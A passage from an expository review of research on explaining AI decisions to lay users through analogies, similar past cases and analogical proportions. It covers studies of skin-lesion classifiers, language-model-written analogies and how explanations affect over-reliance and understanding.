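| They couldn't connect the comparison with the medical sign | 16 |
| The comparison didn't make sense | 13 |
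| It wasn't relevant | 10 |
| They didn't understand it | 9 |
| It wasn't necessary | 7 |

Most of these people had trouble with the comparison, while a few understood it but had no use for it. One participant wrote that the analogies were "essentially saying water is wet" and didn't explain the medical concepts. That criticism is accurate, since the analogies explained only how much each concept counted. Someone who wanted to know what streaks are would look for a resemblance to a beak and find none. That may be why so many people saw no connection, and some asked for comparisons from a field closer to medicine.

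Another participant warned that an analogy for something simple can seem condescending or irritating and put off the person it is meant to help. Others liked the analogies, including one who found them useful for "laymen like myself".

Rewriting the analogies for each user would address only some of these complaints, because someone who can't see what birds have to do with skin is unlikely to be happier with a comparison from their favourite sport, and people who already find the sentence clear don't need an analogy.

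### Intuition and plausibility

He and colleagues suspect that intuition limited the effect any explanation could have. When they asked participants how they had decided, 91 mentioned the image itself, 77 the example lesions from the start of the study, 77 the explanations, 68 their intuition and 62 the AI's advice. One person labelled a lesion malignant if it made them feel uncomfortable.

One benign lesion seems to have had this effect on almost everyone. Only 4% of participants called it benign at first, and they were more confident about it than about any other image. After the AI correctly advised that it was benign, 37% agreed. It was the only image for which people became less confident after the advice. He and colleagues see overconfidence here, but there is little sign of it in the other images. On ten of the 14, people's average confidence in their first answer was almost exactly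 at the midpoint of the scale, so most people seem to have known they were guessing.

The other part of the researchers' account is that people tend to assume a decision is correct if its explanation is plausible, so an analogy that seems silly could make them reject good advice. Yang, Folke and Shafto, in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, describe a similar process, in which people project their own beliefs onto an AI and compare its explanation with the one they would have given.

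Most laypeople couldn't have explained a skin lesion, but they do have opinions about birds and fish. They may therefore have judged the medical claim by what they thought of the comparison. This would be a poor guide to the AI's advice, because the software chose the comparisons at random, so a silly one was just as likely to follow good evidence as bad.

The low RAIR in the analogy group fits this account, but other results don't. The researchers didn't ask how plausible people found the analogies, and used the helpfulness ratings instead. If people's opinion of the analogies had affected their reliance, those who found them helpful should have followed the AI more often. The study found no significant link, although a weak one could have gone undetected with only 115 people.

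### An analogy can't be truer than the explanation it restates

The analogies also depended on the concept-level explanation being faithful, meaning that it described what the model responded to. If the model didn't respond to streaks, an analogy about their importance is wrong too. According to He and colleagues, the analogy may even make matters worse, because a familiar comparison can be more persuasive than a technical term.

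Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found that the concepts in concept bottleneck models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can predict well even when its concepts are meaningless. They replaced the named concepts with random directions in the classifier's numbers. With enough of these directions, the model was almost as accurate as models with real concepts, because the directions preserved most of the information in the original numbers. This problem is less likely with only eight concepts.

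Another experiment by Schmalwasser and colleagues is closer to the skin study. They trained a model to recognise concepts such as "striped" in abstract patterns, then used it on artificial images of single coloured shapes, where they knew which concepts were present. It identified the concepts correctly in 98% of cases on the patterns but only 77% on the shapes. The model still classified almost every shape correctly, because its final step had learned to work with the faulty concept scores. When they replaced that step with a rule that assumed the scores were correct, accuracy fell to 21%.

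The skin model also learned its signs from one dataset and applied them to another. Both contain images of skin lesions, so the mismatch is probably smaller than between abstract patterns and shapes, but He and colleagues didn't measure it. They relied on Yuksekgonul and colleagues' finding that the model's weights agree with medical knowledge, for example that irregular streaks count towards a malignant prediction. This shows that the explanations are medically sensible, but not that the model identifies streaks correctly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also caution that the weights may not reflect causal effects.

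In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026), a model that detects pain in sheep from their faces described six of eleven noses as an "extended V", although human annotators had marked all six as a shallow U. The model predicted that all six sheep were free of pain, and the supposed V shape counted towards that prediction. The model had detected something that is associated with pain-free sheep, but the explanation gave it the wrong name. If a farmer read that an extended-V nose goes with healthy sheep as fish go with oceans, the comparison would make the false description of the nose easier to accept.

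Even an explanation that is faithful to the model can mislead people about medicine. The model in *SkinCon* (2023) treats a scar as a sign that a lesion is benign. Scars often result from harmless processes, but skin cancer can return near the scar left by an earlier operation. An analogy could accurately convey the scar's weight in the model and still wrongly reassure a patient with such a scar.

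The sentences in the skin study encourage this confusion. "Type 1 streaks are definitely a sign of malignancy" sounds like a fact about skin, but the researchers derived it from a contribution of at least 0.5 to one model's score for one image. It would be more accurate to write that the model counted the missing streaks heavily towards a benign diagnosis, and a layperson could understand that without the bird analogy.

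## Explaining by similar cases instead of everyday comparisons

Some participants in the skin cancer study asked for comparisons closer to medicine. The closest comparison is another case of the same kind, such as an earlier lesion that looked similar and turned out to be benign. Researchers call this an example-based explanation. The user can look at the earlier case and judge how similar it is, without having to work out how a comparison with birds applies to a skin lesion.

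### Four journals in proportion

Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, proposed using analogies that stay within the subject. He starts with a weakness of explaining a decision only by pointing to a similar case. Suppose a model puts a mathematics journal in category B, and the journal's manager asks why it isn't in A. If the explanation is that a similar journal is also in B, the manager may wonder whether the two journals differ enough for one to belong in A and the other in B.

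Hüllermeier's alternative is an analogical proportion, in which *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*. The manager's journal is *d*, and the categories of the other three journals are known. Suppose *a* is in category A and *b* is in B, and they differ only in that *a* publishes 100 more articles a year. If *c* is also in A and differs from the manager's journal only by the same 100 articles, the manager can see that this difference can separate a journal in A from one in B.

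Real journals rarely match so neatly, so the method measures how well the proportion holds. For each criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1, the degree is

1 − |(*a* − *b*) − (*c* − *d*)|

if both differences have the same sign, and 0 if they don't. The overall degree is the average across the criteria.

One of Hüllermeier's examples explains why a journal in a dataset of 172 mathematics journals is in category C and not B. In the table, *d* has that journal's real scores, and the scores for the other three are invented.

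| Criterion | *a* (category A) | *b* (category B) | *c* (category B) | *d* (category C) | *a* − *b* | *c* − *d* | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per year | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Impact factor | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Citations in the year of publication | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Articles published | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
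| Median age of cited articles | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 | −0.05 | −0.08 | 0.97 |

The average is 0.98, about the same as Hüllermeier reports for the real journals. Journal *b* differs from *a* by about as much as *d* differs from *c*. In the first pair, that difference comes with a drop of one category, so the manager can expect the same drop in the second. *Some recent advances in reasoning based on analogical proportions* (2022) adds that if the two pairs come from different contexts, the explanation suggests a general rule, because the same change had the same effect in both.

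Hüllermeier sees an advantage in a system having far more proportions to choose from than similar cases. With 171 other journals, there are about 4.9 million ways to choose *a*, *b* and *c*. But with so much choice, a system might also find a convincing proportion for the wrong category. Hüllermeier suggests showing several proportions, which would help if the system included any that pointed to a different category.

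He didn't test the idea on people, so it is unknown whether a real manager would follow or accept the reasoning. He calls his evidence "anecdotal" and recommends a study with experts in the relevant field.

### Showing where the AI went wrong before

Researchers have tested the simpler form, in which people see the most similar past cases. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared it with feature attribution in a study of 26 people who thought aloud as they worked. Half judged from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half read online biographies and chose the person's profession from a list of five.

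Participants judged 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with the AI's advice, eight with each type of explanation. The AI was right in five of the eight cases in each set. The example-based explanation showed the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each, so people could see whether the AI had been wrong about them.

| Task | Accuracy alone | With features | With similar cases |
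|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The AI got 62.5% right, so people who saw similar cases did better than they or the AI did alone. Copying the correct answer from the nearest case would have got only 63% right on income and 60% on professions, so they must have done more than copy.

Similar cases also led to less over-reliance than features did. Across both tasks, the published counts give an RSR of 0.63 with similar cases and 0.42 with features. RAIR was somewhat lower with similar cases (0.62) than with features (0.71). These figures are rough, because participants didn't see their first answers again and could have changed a guess by chance.

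Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how each format fits people's intuitions. Some participants overrode the AI because they were confident in their own answer, like one who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot. Highlighting could interfere with such judgments, and one participant complained that it made them "think less". People shown similar cases could still look first at the case they were judging.

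Participants also used what they knew about particular features. Most people can't say exactly how much age should count in predicting income, and some rejected correct advice because they disagreed slightly with the weight given to a feature. Comparing whole cases was easier, and participants sometimes learned something from it. One noticed that a biography mentioned the same organisation as one of the examples, inferred that the organisation was connected with teaching, and switched their answer from "psychologist" to "teacher".

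The third reason to override the AI was a sign that it was unreliable, and the counts suggest that this reason mattered most. The AI had been wrong about both examples in 23 of the 78 cases where its advice was wrong, and in none of the 130 cases where its advice was right. Participants gave the correct answer in 20 of those 23 cases, but in only 14 of the other 55 cases where the advice was wrong (25%). With features instead of examples, they were correct in 21% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from seeing the AI's past mistakes rather than from the resemblance between cases.

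The study was small, and Chen and colleagues call its statistics exploratory. The overall improvement over working alone was significant for professions (p = 0.04) but only marginally significant for income (p = 0.07). 42% of the participants considered themselves experts in machine learning or AI tools, so they weren't typical laypeople. Because nobody received advice without an explanation, the study can't show that similar cases are better than no explanation.

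Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Eleven preferred features and ten preferred similar cases, but seven of the eleven who preferred features made better decisions with similar cases.

### Similar birds without names

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, did include a group that received advice alone. They asked 274 people to identify the species of birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. The study used the two-stage format, and the AI was right in seven of the 12 cases.

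One group saw no explanation, another feature highlights, a third the two most similar photographs from the training data, and a fourth similar photographs with highlights.

| Group | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.7% | 66.9% | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Features | 61.4% | 65.5% | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
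| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Casolin and colleagues combined the two groups that saw similar photographs for their main comparisons. RAIR was significantly higher in the combined group than among people shown features, and RSR was significantly lower than among people shown no explanation. So people who saw similar photographs were more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Their final accuracy was no better than that of people who saw no explanation.

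This seems to contradict the earlier study, in which similar cases made people less willing to follow the AI than features did. But the two studies' examples contained different information. Chen and colleagues showed the AI's past predictions and the correct answers, while Casolin and colleagues left out all labels, because feature highlights don't provide them either.

Without labels, the photographs could easily seem to confirm the AI's answer. In ten of the 12 cases, both showed the species that the AI had named, even if the bird in question was a different species. A participant could compare the photographs with the reference pictures and see that they matched the AI's answer, but couldn't see whether the AI had been right about them.

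The two results are compatible if examples reduce over-reliance only when they reveal the AI's mistakes. An earlier experiment by Wang and Yin fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues report that it used only examples the model had classified correctly, and that it found no evidence that these improved decisions more than features did. But the studies also differed in their tasks and participants, and thinking aloud may have made people more careful. A direct test would show everyone the same set of similar cases and vary only the labels.

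### Whether the user can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person and an AI make better decisions together than either would alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes the AI's reasoning.

Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, you have to trust it or solve the maze yourself. If it draws the path, you can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia, you can read that sentence. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights some praise, the rest of the review may still be negative, so the highlighted text isn't enough to check the AI's answer.

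Fok and Weld classify 29 results from earlier research. In 21, the explanation didn't let people verify the AI's answer, and people working with the AI did no better than the better of the two alone. In five, the explanation did let people verify the answer, and people working with the AI did better than either alone. In the other three, they also did better than either alone, even though they couldn't verify the answer. However, advice with a confidence score had worked too, so the explanation may have added nothing.

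This pattern supports the argument, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification. The successful explanations also came mostly from puzzles and factual questions, which differ from medical or financial decisions in other ways. Nobody can verify today whether a borrower will repay a loan next year, so no explanation in the loan study could have passed the full test.

Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right, as RAIR and RSR do. Two identical loan applications may receive the same advice, yet one borrower repays and the other doesn't. Following the advice would then count as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether people followed the AI when it was more likely than they were to be right, and their own judgement when it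 wasn't. By that standard, a participant in the loan study who always followed the system would have relied on it sensibly, despite an RSR of 0.

### Making mistakes cheaper to find

Even when an explanation makes it possible to check an AI's answer, checking can still take too much effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in five experiments with 731 people. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a correct answer, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth the effort.

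Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, 340 people saw the suggested exit either alone or with a highlighted path. The path reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes (50 rows and columns), but not in the easy or medium ones. People can find the exit of an easy maze without much help, so a path saves them little effort.

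The format of the explanation mattered too. A second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information, but people had to trace every step themselves, and over-reliance was no lower than with no explanation. In a small exploratory experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed wrong advice. In another experiment, people followed wrong advice less often when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

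These results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but the mazes made the AI's mistakes unusually easy to spot. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, and everyone knows a path can't do that. A real model can give a wrong answer for reasons that look sound, and a patient may not know enough to spot a mistake even when the explanation contains one.

### Checking a beak, a journal and a lesion

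The beak comparison gives the user nothing useful to check, because confirming that a beak is a sign of a bird provides no information about the lesion or the model.

Users can look for differences between a similar case and the current one and, if the explanation includes the labels, see whether the AI was right last time. This is only weak evidence, because two lesions can look alike when one is benign and the other malignant. Fok and Weld therefore class similar cases among the explanations that don't allow verification. But they also describe verification as a matter of degree, and cite the study by Chen and colleagues as an example of explanations helping by exposing serious errors.

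Hüllermeier's proportions fall somewhere in between. The manager can look up the four journals and check the subtraction, but this confirms only that the proportion holds, not that the category is right. The manager at least knows what the criteria mean, whereas a layperson comparing two lesions may not know which differences matter. A similar case could therefore be much more useful to a dermatologist than to a patient.

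The experiments with similar cases and mazes date from 2023 and 2024 and used conventional classifiers or a simulated AI, so they don't show how well people can check the answers of a chatbot that responds to follow-up questions. In the small 2026 experiment *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy, which is consistent with Fok and Weld's argument.

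### Explanations for people who aren't deciding

Many people want an explanation without having a decision to make, which is the best reply to Fok and Weld. The journal's manager can't overrule the category, and someone refused a loan can't approve it, but both may want to know the reason for the result and what they could change. Fok and Weld accept this and limit their claim to decisions about individual cases. They add that explanations can help developers find faults in a model, regulators audit it and experts learn from it.

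This is also a reasonable defence of everyday analogies, since a patient might want to understand a diagnosis without judging whether it is right. But the analogies would then have to improve understanding. The skin cancer study found no sign that they did, although its test wasn't suited to what they conveyed.

The evidence on this point is better for similar cases. In the second part of their study, Casolin and colleagues hid the AI's answer and asked people to guess it from the explanation. When the AI was wrong and both photographs showed the species it had named, people who saw the photographs guessed its answer about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw only features. Yet in the first part, similar photographs had made people more likely to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

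Casolin and colleagues also question how much understanding this shows, because people could work out which species the AI would name without knowing why. A harder test would be to ask people what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. Hüllermeier's proportions suit that question better because they show how large a difference in scores separates one category from the next.

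## Analogies written by language models

The skin cancer study had only 37 analogies to draw on, all written by crowd workers. A language model can write a new analogy for every piece of evidence in seconds, at almost no cost. But someone still has to judge which analogies are sound, and neither models nor readers do this reliably.

### From a source to an explanation

*Teaching Through Analogies* (Barakat and Kochmar, 2026) divides how models write analogies into three steps to see where they go wrong. The model first finds a source to compare with the target, such as the solar system for an atom. It then lists which parts of the source correspond to parts of the target. Finally, it writes an explanation that connects the corresponding parts. The paper tests twelve models from six families, including GPT, Llama and Gemini. All date from 2024 or 2025, and many are small, so the strongest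 models of 2026 may do better.

The standard for comparison was SCAR, a collection of 400 analogies in which people had matched the parts of two systems. One entry compares breathing to an engine, matching oxygen to fuel, the lungs to the combustion chamber and the breathing muscles to the piston.

Models did fairly well at finding sources for analogies. Each suggested 20 sources per target, and for about 75% of the targets, the best models suggested at least one that resembled a source people had chosen. But the test was lenient, because a loose similarity in meaning counted as a match and a model with 20 tries may sometimes succeed by luck.

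The second step seems to be the weakest. When models received the parts of both systems in random order, the best one matched all of them correctly in 78% of the analogies, compared with 86% for people in an earlier study. But when models had to generate the source's parts themselves, even the best produced only 47% of the parts that people had listed. Some of the other answers may have been acceptable. Matching the lungs with the engine's air intake, for example, could count as wrong even if a teacher would accept it.

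For the last step, Barakat and Kochmar varied the information they gave the models. They tested each of the three settings in the table with and without background descriptions of the two systems, making six settings in total. The scores measure how similar in meaning the models' explanations were to those in SCAR, with a maximum of 1.

| What the model received | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Only the names of the two systems | 0.72 |
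| Names and an unmatched list of each system's parts | 0.85 |
| Names and the parts already matched in pairs | 0.83 |

Background descriptions barely changed the scores, while the lists of parts raised them considerably. The scoring method accounts for part of this increase, because the explanations in SCAR go through the same parts one by one, and a model that receives the parts will naturally write something similar. The scores don't measure whether a student would learn more from what the model writes.

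Models do better when they only have to recognise a good analogy. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) used 18 problems from a classic psychology experiment. In one, a teacher burns down the principal's office because he gave himself a raise but refused her one. In the matching story, a sailor blows up the captain's cabin because the captain took a holiday but refused him leave. A decoy story has much the same events, but the sailor attacks the cabin before the captain announces his holiday, so the attack can't be revenge. Llama 3.1 70B picked the right story 85% of the time, as often as people did, but it was also one of the two models that reached 47% when Barakat and Kochmar asked for the parts of a source.

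### Repair crews and gasoline

Barakat and Kochmar had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge the analogies, because checking thousands by hand would cancel much of the benefit of generating them automatically. It scored each comparison from 1 to 3 on whether it made intuitive sense, whether the parts of the two things corresponded and whether it would help a learner. The models' first suggestions averaged 2.46 for intuitive sense but only 1.84 for the correspondence of parts, so the comparisons tended to sound better than they were. Choosing the suggestion whose name was closest in meaning to the target lowered the average over all three scores from 2.07 to 1.66.

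To check the judge, seven graduate students rated 45 comparisons, three for each of 15 concepts. One of the best was Gemini 2.5's comparison of platelets to a "tiny repair crew". Platelets are cell fragments in blood that gather at a wound and help to seal it, so the comparison conveys what they do. The students consistently gave it high scores for intuitive sense and for helping a learner.

Qwen3 14B wrote one of the poor analogies, comparing the diffusion of a gas to gasoline. Diffusion is the gradual spreading of molecules through a space, and gasoline has little to do with it apart from sharing the letters "gas". GPT-4.1 nano made a similar mistake when it compared a random forest to a tree. A random forest is a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many "decision trees", so a beginner would learn far more from Gemini's comparison with a voting committee.

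The judge's scores correlated only moderately with the students'. The average correlation was 0.51 for how much a comparison would help a learner, 0.37 for how much intuitive sense it made and 0.34 for how well its parts corresponded. Barakat and Kochmar conclude that the judge ranks comparisons more reliably than it scores them. But its average correlation with the students' rankings, calculated from the published figures, was 0.50, no higher than for its helpfulness scores.

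The students didn't agree closely with one another either (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.34 and 0.38 for the three scores), which limits how well any judge could match them. They still agreed more than the experts who rated the crowd workers' analogies, perhaps because absurd suggestions like gasoline are easy to agree on. Agreement was lowest on whether the parts corresponded, both among the students and between them and the judge, so an automatic judge is least dependable at detecting the most common fault in models' analogies.

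These ratings also mainly concern the choice of source. The students read a description of each system and looked for corresponding parts themselves, and the judge was instructed to consider whether properties of the source *could* map to the target. A repair crew can be a good source for platelets even if the model then matches the crew's members with the wrong things. Barakat and Kochmar acknowledge that they didn't test the process from start to finish, where an error in the first step would carry over into the next two.

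### A test in a Chinese high school

*Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested what students learn from analogies written by language models. The researchers first asked GPT-4o for three analogies for each of ten concepts from physics and biology textbooks. Only 16 of the 30 were correct. Some contradicted physics or common sense, some misrepresented the concept, and some gave the same object two roles. The researchers added four rules to the prompt to prevent these errors, but again only 16 of 30 analogies were correct. When the model picked the best analogy for each concept, six of its ten picks were correct, about as many as would be expected by chance.

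The quality of the analogies depended heavily on the subject. All five biology analogies that the model picked were correct. Of the five for physics, three were wrong, one was correct but required students to imagine things that don't exist, and one was an example of the concept rather than an analogy.

Shao and colleagues then tested 49 students aged 15 to 17 on four concepts they hadn't studied. One group could refer to textbook explanations, and the other could refer to the same explanations, each preceded by an analogy. The students answered five multiple-choice questions per concept and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers could use 44 of the test papers, 22 from each group.

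The students with analogies did significantly better in biology (p = 0.042) but not in physics. In interviews, they said the physics texts were short enough to understand directly, whereas the analogies gave them an overview of the long biology texts. But both biology analogies in the test were correct, while one of the physics analogies was wrong and the other was the imaginative one. Students also scored higher in physics to begin with, which left less room for improvement. The test therefore can't show how much of the difference was due to the subject rather than the quality of the analogies.

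Even a correct analogy could mislead students. One question was about the immune response, in which cells such as B cells recognise foreign substances called antigens, and plasma cells release antibodies against them. The analogy covered the plasma cells but left out the cells that recognise antigens. Students who read it were 27 percentage points less likely to answer the question correctly, and some seem to have concluded that plasma cells recognise antigens.

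The textbook passage below the analogy contained the right answer. Two of the four students interviewed from this group said they read the analogy first, answered the questions, and didn't go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear. This resembles over-reliance on AI advice, since the students stopped checking once an answer looked good enough.

### More confidence than knowledge

The analogies made students significantly more confident in both subjects, but their scores rose only in biology. The analogies raised confidence most for wave-particle duality, the concept with the imaginative analogy, where scores didn't change significantly. On one question about blood sugar, students given the analogy were more confident but no more accurate.

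Confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy in both groups, at no more than 0.2 for any concept. The analogies raised students' confidence, but that confidence was a poor guide to what they knew even without analogies.

Analogies written by people can have the same effect. In *Reading analogies can lead to illusions of understanding in Geoscience*, Wiley, Griffin and colleagues gave undergraduates textbook excerpts on topics such as glaciers and earthquakes. Simple analogies didn't improve the students' understanding, but made them think they had understood better. Wiley and Jaeger (2015) reported in *Reading an Analogy Can Cause the Illusion of Comprehension* that graphs and analogies may also make it harder for sixth-graders to judge what they have learned about climate change.

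A likely reason is that readers mistake their knowledge of the source for knowledge of the target. Readers can easily picture a repair crew at work, and that ease may feel like understanding platelets. Good prose strengthens the feeling, because readers often take clumsy or contradictory writing as a sign that the author is confused. Language models seldom write that way. Only one of the first 30 analogies from GPT-4o contradicted itself, but about a quarter misrepresented the concept.

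Readers who don't know the target can't see such a misrepresentation, just as Bill couldn't see what was wrong with his theory of the thermostat. For example, Llama 3.1 70B suggested "half-life" as an analogy for isotope dating, which finds an object's age from the radioactive atoms left in it. The method relies on the half-life, the time in which half of the atoms decay, to calculate that age. Someone who knows this will find the comparison circular, but a beginner may accept it as an ordinary analogy. This comparison was among those the graduate students disagreed about most.

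Some of the high-school students noticed that the analogy for nuclear fission and fusion was wrong, but they had the textbook explanation on the same sheet. A patient reading a biopsy report usually has no such explanation to check an analogy against.

### Saying where the comparison breaks down

Teachers commonly deal with this problem by telling students where an analogy stops working. Shao and colleagues recommend teacher-checked exercises that reveal an analogy's limits, but they didn't test whether these work. Of the two teachers they interviewed, the biology teacher accepted a six-step teaching model that includes pointing out the differences between source and target, but the physics teacher didn't want to point them out while introducing a concept.

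The warning would have to be specific. The students who answered the question about plasma cells needed to know that the analogy left out the cells that recognise antigens, so "No analogy is perfect" wouldn't have helped them. Similarly, the comparison with a beak would have needed a warning that a cancer can lack irregular streaks.

A language model could write such warnings, but it would have to detect the flaw in its own analogy. GPT-4o wasn't good at this, since giving it explicit rules against the common errors didn't increase the number of correct analogies. Newer models may be better. A warning also makes the explanation longer, and many participants in the skin cancer study already seem to have skipped the comparisons.

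Wiley and colleagues had more success elaborating the analogies with images, which helped students understand the texts better and judge their own understanding more accurately. This suggests that readers benefit from help in working out how the two sides of an analogy match. It doesn't show whether a sentence about the analogy's limits would have the same effect.

### What teachers did with the analogies

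The teachers could correct the analogies because they knew their subjects. In a one-week trial, Shao and colleagues gave the physics teacher four analogies and the biology teacher nine. Each teacher used some of their analogies in one class of 25 and taught another class of 25 as usual.

The teachers kept only six of the 13 analogies and changed three of those. To explain how a motion can be divided into tiny intervals, the physics teacher replaced a jigsaw puzzle with the pixels of a screen, which his students knew better. The biology teacher rejected a comparison between catalysis, the speeding up of a reaction, and a high-speed elevator. She was also teaching that proteins transport substances, and an elevator transports people, so students might have confused catalysis with transport. No general test of quality would have caught this problem, because it depended on what else she was teaching.

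Both teachers thought the analogies helped. The physics teacher reported that the class with analogies scored nearly 20% higher on a ten-question homework. He attributed this to the other class confusing average and instantaneous velocity, which he had compared to a film and a snapshot for the class with analogies. This is weak evidence, because each teacher knew which class had the analogies and only two classes took part. The biology teacher saw no clear difference for simpler topics.

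Teachers also found uses for flawed analogies. Six teachers later tried a system that wrote analogies for them, and each rated between 40% and 80% of its analogies as having some value. One saved some of the bad ones so that students could find the mistakes. So even if many of a model's analogies are wrong, they can be a useful source of ideas for people who know the subject well enough to judge them, which a patient or loan applicant may not.

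### A good analogy for the wrong reason

An explanation of an AI output is harder to check than an analogy about proteins. A teacher can check the analogy against a textbook, but the explanation describes why a particular model gave a particular answer, which textbooks don't cover.

Suppose someone shows a language model a photograph that the classifier labelled "dog" because of the grass, and asks it to explain the label. The model may answer that a snout identifies a dog as a trunk identifies an elephant. An expert on animals would find nothing wrong with this, since the claim about dogs is reasonable and the comparison is apt. But the classifier never used the snout, so the user will trust it for a false reason.

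Some developers therefore use the language model only to put reasons into words, not to find them. *EvalxNLP* (2025) describes a tool that first calculates how much each part of the input contributed to a classifier's prediction, then gives these scores to the language model to explain. This makes the language model less likely to invent a reason, but the explanation can still be wrong if the scores don't reflect how the classifier made its prediction or if the language model misreads them.

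No published study seems to have tested model-written analogies by themselves as explanations of AI outputs. In the closest study, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of the kind experts use to interpret models. Everyone saw each chart once alone and once with a six-part text by GPT-5.6 Sol, in which one part was an "example or analogy".

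With the text, people's agreement that they understood how the model worked rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who had used such charts the least gained the most. The analogy's effect is unknown because nobody saw the text without it. It may have been small, since the published example, about a faulty circuit board, compares a heatmap to a visual pointer, which is close to a literal description of a heatmap.

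The higher trust may also have had little to do with understanding. The prompt told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any known improvements in accuracy, and the text about the circuit board reports that heatmaps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A reader could trust the prediction more because of that sentence alone.

Truss and colleagues did not test what people understood, and they accept that a logical-sounding text may have created only an illusion of understanding. People also spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, even though the circuit board text has almost 200 words and would take close to 50 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. Either the text saved them time in deciphering the chart, or many of them skimmed it.

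*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations in ordinary language, though not analogies. The explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations therefore did not make people better at spotting bad advice, and a fluent analogy for a reason that the AI never used would make bad advice even harder to spot.

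## Analogies fitted to a person's surroundings and interests

A language model can write a separate analogy for each reader, but someone still has to decide whether to fit it to where the reader lives, what they like or what they know. These are easy to confuse because people usually know most about the places and hobbies they spend time on. But someone can love a football team without being able to explain the offside rule, and an accountant may know tax law thoroughly but have no interest in it outside work.

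### Landmarks near the reader's home

News articles often mention distances and areas that readers can't picture. *Generating Personalized Spatial Analogies for Distances and Areas* (Kim, Hullman and Agrawala, 2016) describes a system that restates them using places near the reader. If the reader lives 5.5 miles from a park, the system can explain that 11 miles is twice the distance to the park. For an area, it uses the size of a landmark.

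The system draws on 242,194 American places from the review site Yelp. It scores each one and chooses the place with the lowest score:

score = 5 × (distance from the reader) + 1 / (number of photos + 1) + 4 × (multiplier penalty)

The first term represents personal familiarity, since people know the places near their home best. The second represents fame, which the system estimates from the number of photos on Flickr. The multiplier is the number by which the reader multiplies the landmark's distance or area to get the one in the article. Multipliers from 1 to 3 have no penalty because people find them easiest. The penalty is 0.1 for multipliers from 3 to 10, 1 plus half the excess over 10 for multipliers from 10 upwards, and 1 divided by the multiplier for those below 1.

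Suppose an article mentions a site of 200 acres. The table scores four invented parks, with distances in miles.

| Park | Acres | Distance | Photos | Multiplier | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing field | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 6 | 27.5 |
| Large park | 400 | 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 2 | 13.1 |
| Medium park | 100 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Famous park | 150 | 8 | 99,999 | 1.33 | 0 | 40.0 |

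The system would choose the medium park and explain that the site is twice the park's size. This park is fairly close and makes the arithmetic easy, though it is neither the nearest nor the most famous. Fame hardly affects the result, because the photo term can't exceed 1 and is almost 0 for any place with a few dozen photos.

Kim and colleagues tested the system with 40 online workers, who each read ten articles with one measurement highlighted. Some articles had no analogy, some had a map with a landmark near the reader, and some had a map with a landmark chosen for a person standing at the Empire State Building. The workers gave ratings on seven-point scales:

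| Version of the article | Familiarity of the landmark | Helpfulness for understanding the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| No analogy | | 2.41 |
| New York landmark | 3.62 | 3.63 |
| Nearby landmark | 5.39 | 4.31 |

People found nearby landmarks more helpful than New York landmarks, but the New York landmarks alone produced almost two-thirds of the improvement. One reader had often walked the trails around the landmark in their analogy. Another, from upstate New York, couldn't picture distances in the city. A third had never been to Central Park but had a rough idea of its size from films.

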